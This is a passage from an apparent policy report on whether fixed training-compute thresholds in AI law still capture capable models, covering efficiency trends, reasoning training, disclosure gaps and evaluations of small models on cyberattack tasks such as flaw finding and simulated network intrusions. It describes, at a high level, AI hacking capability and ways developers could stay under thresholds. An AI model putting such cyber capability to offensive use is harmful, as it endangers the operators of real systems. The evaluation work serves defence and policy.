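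They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Hoffmann's better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in large models, contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

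Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10^17 operations, so the figure of 352 depends on a trend continuing over five more orders of magnitude. The growth of the Transformer's advantage within the tested range is better established than that figure.

If the finding holds, developers with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than those with small ones. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period. But 10^16 operations cost about one cent on the chip assumed earlier. A start-up with $5 million can buy about 3.6 × 10^24, well within the range where the estimated gains are in the thousands. The finding is therefore evidence that hobbyists won't soon train today's frontier models at home, but much weaker evidence that a modestly funded company couldn't.

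It also makes past rates a weaker guide to future ones. Developers adopted the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data years ago, so a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 already benefits from both. Matching its abilities with less compute will require new improvements. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same efficient variant. The models' efficiency improves by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary Transformer, because the variant halves the compute needed at every size.

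Better data may be one reason the compute needed falls. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Improving both together reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, which they attribute partly to the small scale of their experiments and their choice of fairly easy tests. Anyone can download the text collections, so small developers share in the gain from better data. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

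### Estimates from released models

Studies of recent commercial models mostly find faster change. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least compute with which any model reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. A model first reached that score in January 2023, so the halving time was five months or less. Including small developers, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold, but a few unusual models can greatly change a minimum like this.

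At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to the amount of compute used. Together with the previous result, this supports both sides of the earlier argument about small and large models. They also found that efficiency varies widely within companies. After adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A single compute threshold therefore covers models of very different ability, even when they are released at the same time.

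*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had achieved it. The median yearly drop was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, to distinguish it from the gains that better methods bring to the leading models. Catch-up progress is more relevant to a fixed threshold because it includes every way of reaching an old ability with less compute, including distillation.

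In the online discussion of Scher's analysis, a critic objected that the estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold depending on the score, and that newer models may be better tuned to the tests. They may also use more inference compute, which the analysis leaves out. Scher reran the analysis without two models the critic considered unusually inefficient, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Their forecasts ended up fairly close. Scher expects a 20-fold drop over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200, while the critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low and forecast about 13 for one score.

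Other estimates from late 2025 and 2026 are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of running open-weight models, after adjusting for cheaper chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, giving half the weight to that price-based measure, and gets about 2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing research from 2024. With post-training included, however, Ho's own best guess has risen to 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

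| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with public recipes and data | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
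| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute for a modest score, major developers | At least 6-fold | 5 months or less |
| Ho's 2026 article | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Scher | Least compute for a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from measuring different things. The slower estimates mostly leave out post-training and distillation, both of which help a developer stay below a threshold. The faster ones include them but rely on few models and on tests that developers have learned to optimise for. Eight months is therefore a reasonable halving time for the compute used in the first training run, but the compute needed for the finished model probably halves faster. None of these studies measured dangerous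 abilities, such as helping someone work with a pathogen, and the compute needed for those could fall at a quite different rate.

### Reasoning training

Most thresholds count an operation in post-training the same as one in pre-training, the first large run on text. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that equal counting increasingly understates what models can do. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so total compute indicated ability fairly well. Developers have since added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through hard problems at length.

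Epoch's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Part of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

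In a separate 2025 analysis for Epoch, Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved on tests of this kind by about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 9 × 10^23 for reasoning training. The total of 9.9 × 10^24 is just below the EU's threshold, but on those tests the model would perform about as well as one pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

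Reinforcement learning still produced large gains in 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that $2.6 million of it raised the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on a programming test from 58.4 to 72.6. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in this kind of training. At that efficiency, and at $2 an hour for the chip assumed earlier, $2.6 million would buy 2 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows its index of the best models' abilities rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

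None of this shows that an operation used for reasoning training still improves a model more than one used for pre-training. The closest test is *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which examined how best to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent in models with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent in models with 680 million. At the best division, an extra operation must improve the model equally in either stage, since otherwise moving compute from one stage to the other would make the model better. Epoch's claim is plausible for o1 because OpenAI had used so little compute for reasoning training. The advantage should shrink as developers use more. At small compute budgets, the researchers found that extra pre-training improved models more than reasoning training did.

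Epoch estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace at which it would soon rival pre-training. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the underlying model. A company that did this to another developer's model would far exceed the one-third limit in the EU's guidelines.

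Epoch's warning thus held most clearly during the transition, when only some models had had reasoning training. If most developers settle near the best division of compute, the total could become a better guide again, especially since the 2026 experiments found that performance changes little near the optimum. But those experiments used models thousands of times smaller than frontier ones, and the total would still leave out some relevant compute. Epoch points to the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, which took 12.7 percent of the cost in MiMo's case, and to the teacher models used in distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

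### How quickly a fixed threshold decays

If the compute needed for an ability halves every h months, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The table applies this formula to an ability that takes 10^26 operations, California's threshold. The halving times of five and fourteen months are close to the ends of Ho and colleagues' interval, and the last row uses Ho's newer guess. Costs are calculated at $2 a chip-hour.

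| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | After three years | Cost after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 47 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | $6 million | 27 months |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | $900,000 | 17 months |
| 3.6 months | 10^24 | 10^23 | $140,000 | 12 months |

After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the original interval give compute requirements that differ 25-fold, or 170-fold if the newer guess is included. At the slowest rate, the EU's threshold would still cover models with this ability. At the eight-month rate it would not, and training such a model would cost $6 million, about as much as a small company can raise. Epoch finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and three years of growth at that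 rate would reduce the cost to about $2 million.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in late 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 4.4 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. That is only about four times the 10^23 at which the EU's lightest duties for general-purpose models begin.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. It concludes that a threshold meant to stop dangerous training must keep falling, and that the approach would fail if a single consumer chip became enough for such training. If the compute needed halves every eight months, one data-centre chip running for a year could match the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations after about eight and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that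 would take about four years. Both estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate. This is doubtful if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the past gain came from two changes, because developers have already made both.

### Correcting the threshold with effective compute

Legislators could in principle set the threshold in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. An effective threshold of 10^26 operations with 2023 as its base year would keep covering models with the abilities that took 10^26 operations in 2023, even as the compute needed for those abilities fell. But the rate of that fall is uncertain, and the estimate used can decide whether the law covers a model. If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency improves by a factor of 22.6 in three years, so a model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10^24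 operations has an effective compute of 1.1 × 10^26 and is above the threshold. If it halves every fourteen months, the factor is only 5.9, and the same model is below the threshold at 3 × 10^25.

To calculate the figure, a regulator must choose a reference model, and Gundlach and colleagues' example shows that this choice alone can change the result from rapid progress to no progress. The strict definition also requires knowing how well the old method would have performed with today's compute. Nobody has trained models with the old method at that scale, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones. Distilled models fit the definition badly, because their efficiency depends on a larger model that somebody had to train first.

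The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro but 11-fold on hard mathematics over the same period. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate for biology, and would have to replace any test once most models scored close to full marks.

Finally, much of the necessary information is private. Ho finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend, and developers keep their best methods secret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently, so an industry-wide average multiplier would be far too low for one company and too high for another. A developer could calculate its own multiplier but would have a reason to understate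 it, and a cloud provider can count operations but cannot check the multiplier.

Lowering an ordinary compute threshold on a fixed schedule would be simpler. Epoch thinks periodic updates would be enough if only pre-training methods were improving, but probably aren't enough now that developers keep changing how they train. The schedule would also have to assume how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. California reviews its definitions once a year. Over a year, a threshold that was right at the start becomes 1.8 times too high if the compute needed halves every fourteen months, 2.8 times too high if it halves every eight months, and ten times too high if Ho's latest guess is right.

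## Observation: which released models the thresholds catch

More released models now exceed a fixed compute threshold, and some capable models now fall below it. But developers publish so little about training compute that outsiders often have to guess which side of a threshold a model is on.

### How many models cross each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute that AI companies will use, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This rate is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, which past data on training compute imply, and 3.4-fold, which comes from a more detailed forecast by Dean (2024) and gets three times the weight. They then assume that 40 percent of the total compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent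 in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into running models and into research.

The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of that year's largest. In 2023, training released models took about 1.35 × 10^26 operations. About 1.22 × 10^26 of that went to models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25, the upper figure being the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. If a typical model in this range took 2 × 10^25, the compute was enough for about six. The simulation draws models at random from each size range until they use up that range's share of the compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the largest model's share of the total, among other things. The table gives their median results.

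| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25, total by end of year | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Models above 10^26, total by end of year | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The uncertainty is large. For 2028 the 90 percent intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

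The number of models crossing a fixed threshold rises every year, whereas a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 a year. The difference is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first two rows are running totals and the third counts only new models. In 2028 alone, about 48 new models would cross 10^25 and 34 would cross 10^26. From 2025 to 2028, the moving threshold would catch about 60 models, compared with 81 for the fixed threshold of 10^26. The moving threshold would reduce regulators' work mainly in the later years.

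Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent interval. This was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 provides a better test. It has 33 models above 10^25, almost exactly halfway between the forecast totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. The two forecasts use different methods but the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

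The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. This matters little near the frontier but a lot at lower levels of compute. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. The database also counts all models built on one large training run as a single model, which a law might not do. On the other hand, some models in the forecasts will never be sold in Europe or the United States.

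The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. A forecast of 165 models therefore does not mean that anywhere near 165 firms would write safety frameworks, and California's revenue test would reduce the number of firms further.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, including many that pose no catastrophic risk. The number of models covered cannot by itself show that many of them pose no such risk. If danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how it compares with its rivals, then 81 models above 10^26 may mean that more models are dangerous, and a threshold tied to the largest training run would exempt most of them.

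### How much of the compute data is guesswork

Epoch AI had high-precision compute estimates for only nine of the 33 models on its 2025 list. It rated its estimates for another 14 as low-precision and for the other 10 as speculative. It thought 22 further models were below 10^25 operations but could not rule them out. When developers had published too little for either of the standard calculations, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, it gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

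Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its figures "confident" if they are accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. The model might be below the EU's threshold or as much as twenty times California's.

Fewer compute figures have been available since then. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 includes 24 models from the first five months of that year, but gives a compute figure for only one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI measures for frontier language models, one would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026.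 Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that developers stopped disclosing their compute.

This makes it impossible to check from public data whether 24 models exceeded 10^26 by the end of 2026. It also makes it hard to set a threshold tied to the largest run. A tenth of the largest known run is 5 × 10^25, but if the trend continued in private, the threshold should be ten times higher. A regulator would need confidential figures from developers to set such a threshold. The European Commission is in a better position than the public, because providers must notify it when a model crosses 10^25.

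### How well compute predicts ability

To compare models, Epoch combines their results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Eight points on the index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart. These are some of the models for which Epoch AI gives both a score and a compute estimate:

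| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 | No | No |
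| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute.

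Across twelve models from February 2025 to January 2026 (the last six in the table and six others from Epoch's data), the correlation between the index score and the logarithm of training compute is about 0.42. Compute alone would explain about 17 percent of the variation in ability. With only twelve models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. Leaving out the three models with speculative compute figures makes the correlation slightly negative, at −0.24.

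Release date strongly affects the correlation. Adding GPT-4, released in 2023, cuts it from 0.42 to 0.08. Adjusting for release date among the original twelve models raises it to about 0.7, and compute and release date together explain a little over half of the variation. So compute seems a fair guide to which of two models released at the same time is more capable, but a poor one when the models were released years apart. A legal threshold that stays fixed for years applies the same compute cutoff to old and new models alike.

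The low correlation is partly due to the choice of models. Eight of the twelve took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and a sample with such a narrow range of compute will show a weaker relationship than one that also includes tiny models. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models across a much broader range and attributed most of the performance of frontier models to compute.

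Those eight models also vary in ability, despite nearly equal compute. Their scores range from 140.8 to 148.2, a spread equal to about six months of progress at the frontier. Some of this is noise, since the uncertainty interval around a single score is often nine points wide or more. But later models tend to score higher, by about 7.6 points per year. The spread grows over longer periods. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 19 points above GPT-4 with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, somewhat fewer than GPT-4 used.

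### Capable models on a single chip

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one top-of-the-range gaming chip, costing under $2,500, with the best models of any size. It used three benchmark measures and a ranking based on users' preferences. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

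Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. For example, in Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about four billion parameters, scored 61 percent on the science test, twice GPT-4's score. But on the broader MMLU-Pro it scored 52 percent, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from 2023.

The study lists these models' parameters but not their training compute, which can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models use around 400 tokens of data per parameter, about 20 times as much as Hoffmann's rule recommends. At that ratio, a model with 32 billion parameters would train on about 13 trillion tokens and take 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold and a fortieth of California's. It would need 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU's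 threshold of 10^25. Almost any model that fits on a gaming chip is therefore likely to be below both thresholds, unless the law also counts the compute of a larger model used to train it.

### How far open-weight models lag

Larger open-weight models need more than a gaming chip, but anyone with access to a few data-centre chips can run them. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag in days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on a web forum, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers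 cannot see.

There are at least three estimates for cybersecurity. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Another comes from a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which The Decoder reported on. The most recent is Epoch's, from October 2026.

| What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
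|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch's index | 3 months in October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Epoch's index | 4 months in May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo | Raschka |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
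| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | About 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks probably measure general ability more accurately, since nobody can train a model on questions they have not seen. If so, the commonly quoted lag of three or four months is too short, perhaps by half. It is hard to tell whether the lag is changing. It shrank in AISI's cybersecurity tests and grew slightly on Epoch's index, but a single strong release could cause differences of this size.

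A lag of a few months can mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla's figures imply that the longest tasks the best closed models can complete are about 1.74 times as long as those the best open-weight models can, so when a closed model can complete a twelve-hour task, an open-weight one can complete a task of about seven hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

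Most open-weight models of 2025 with known compute were below both thresholds. Several of the best Chinese ones took 4 to 5 × 10^24 operations to train, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though a threefold error would be enough to put some of them above 10^25. Much less is known about the compute used for the newest models, and Epoch's May 2026 table has no figure for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6.

Extrapolating from Kimi K2.5 gives a rough estimate of the compute used for the leading open-weight models of December 2026. If compute for the best open-weight models grew fivefold a year from January 2026, like that of frontier models generally, it would now be about 2 × 10^25. If it grew only as fast as between DeepSeek's R1 update in May 2025 and Kimi K2.5, it would be about 9 × 10^24. Both estimates are well below California's threshold, and only the higher one exceeds the EU's.

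A developer can also improve a model a good deal without another large training run. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, a site that tracks the performance of AI models and chips, cites Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. GLM-5.3 leads Epoch's open-weight ranking in cybersecurity, but Epoch's counting method would not treat it as a new model.

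### Old dangers and new ones

Pilz and colleagues argued that the richest developers reach a dangerous ability first and others follow. The measured lags give a rough timeline. If a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is the first to acquire such an ability, an open-weight model trained with 10^25 may have it four to ten months later, and California's law would not cover that second model. Within another year or so, a model with this ability may run on a gaming chip.

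A fixed threshold would therefore miss dangerous models once developers could build them without reaching it, but it could still give some months' warning of the danger. That may be enough time to repair important software, but hardly enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

A threshold gives early warning only if the leading model is above it. AISI finds that the most capable models in its cybersecurity tests have always been closed, but a closed model may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute is right, it was below the threshold that California adopted the following month, while Grok 4, with nearly eight times the compute, was above it. The EU's threshold would have covered both. The most capable model isn't always the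 one that took the most compute, so a threshold meant to catch new dangers needs to be some way below the largest training run.

All of this assumes that general ability is a reasonable stand-in for dangerous ability. Epoch's index and most of the other comparisons rely on tests in subjects like mathematics, programming and science, which don't measure harm. An open-weight model that matches an older closed one on these tests could be months behind it in biology, or level with it, and the estimates for cybersecurity already differ from those for general ability. The scores also don't measure whether anyone has used a model to hurt people. Finding out which small models are dangerous requires testing them on dangerous tasks.

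## Tests: small and specialised models on dangerous tasks

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test, because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated target worked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic limited access so that defenders could repair important software first. If small models can find the same flaws, limiting access to Mythos or setting a threshold for large models will not keep the ability from attackers for long.

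### Finding flaws in software

For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing two of the flaws Mythos is credited with finding. All eight recognised the simpler flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fully worked out the harder one. Training that model took about half as much compute as the EU's threshold.

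The models had a lot of help. Fort had already picked out the flawed function from an operating system and explained what it did. In the essay *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) adds that the question about the harder flaw hinted at its cause. The models also only had to describe an attack, not build a working one. Fort works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so he has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Not all eight models were small, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters.

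Semgrep, which also sells security tools, repeated the test with less help in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a version of DeepSeek R1, eight attempts each to find the flaws in whole files. According to the penetration tester's summary, none identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function to examine. DeepSeek R1 had recognised the simpler flaw in Fort's test, so much of its success there seems to have come from the help. But the leading commercial models failed too, so the result shows a gap between Mythos and the other models tested, rather than between large and small models.

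Attackers could do without the help by running a cheap model on every function in a program, but they would then have to deal with false alarms. When Fort ran six of the models three times each on code in which the simpler flaw had been repaired, they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Freshly repaired code is probably harder to judge than most, but in a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, even a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would produce about 1,000 false reports for each true one.

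Larger models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found false-alarm rates of 10 to 50 percent among frontier models, compared with 9.7 percent for a specialised model running on a single chip. They also argue for building specialised models.

AISLE's researchers ran a bigger test in July 2026. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 known flaws, without describing the flaws, and let each model try four times. The best model found 65. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62, and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b found 40. The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript, which is common in web applications, but only 31 percent of those in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software.

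AISLE's own AI tools had already found all 95 flaws, so these may be easier for AI to find than a typical set. Simecek and colleagues tested no frontier models as detectors, so their scores cannot show how much a larger model would add. Two comparisons that did include leading models had conflicting results. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude had the highest detection rate and Alibaba's Qwen models the lowest, while the open-weight MiniMax model did about as well as Google's and OpenAI's. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of flaws it found, and an open-weight model costing $4.29 a run beat it. But that test covered only one type of flaw, and Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the other models.

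### Size, generation and persistence

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, compared models of different sizes under the same conditions. Each model ran on one graphics card and received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. It then had two hours to produce an input that made the program crash. The researchers used ten tasks and ran each model three times on every task. They classed six tasks as easier and four as harder according to how often the models succeeded. These are the results for six of the twelve versions they tested:

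| Model | Parameters | Easier tasks solved (of 18 runs) | Harder tasks solved (of 12 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8, compressed to run faster | 27 billion | 13 | 8 |

Across all twelve versions, the models succeeded in 85 percent of runs on the easier tasks and 19 percent on the harder ones. Almost any input solves two of the six easier tasks, and excluding those two lowers the first figure to 81 percent.

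The newer 27-billion-parameter models did better on the harder tasks than the older one of the same size. They also took more actions per run on those tasks, with the median rising from 72 for Qwen 3.5 to 203 for Qwen 3.8. Qwen 3.8 often ran out of time until the researchers used the faster version. Part of the gain therefore comes from inference compute, which training thresholds don't include. Like other models of this size, all of these are very likely below the EU's threshold.

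In almost every run that the researchers examined, the model named the right function and correctly explained the flaw. In the failed runs, the model could not turn that explanation into a working input. One model submitted 243 different inputs over two hours, all with the same mistake in the first byte.

### Attacks on whole networks

Finding a flaw is one part of an attack. The UK's AISI tests whether models can carry out the rest on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must get from its first foothold to a final target. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

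Small differences in reliability compound over so many steps. If a model had one try at each step and the steps were independent, it would need about 96 percent reliability per step to finish 3 runs in 10. At 90 percent, it would finish only about 3 in 100. Real models can retry a failed step, so in practice their success depends on how well they notice and correct their mistakes.

This may explain why open-weight models lag further behind on test networks than on short tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the test networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI has fewer test networks than short tasks and treats this comparison as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it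 lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

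| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
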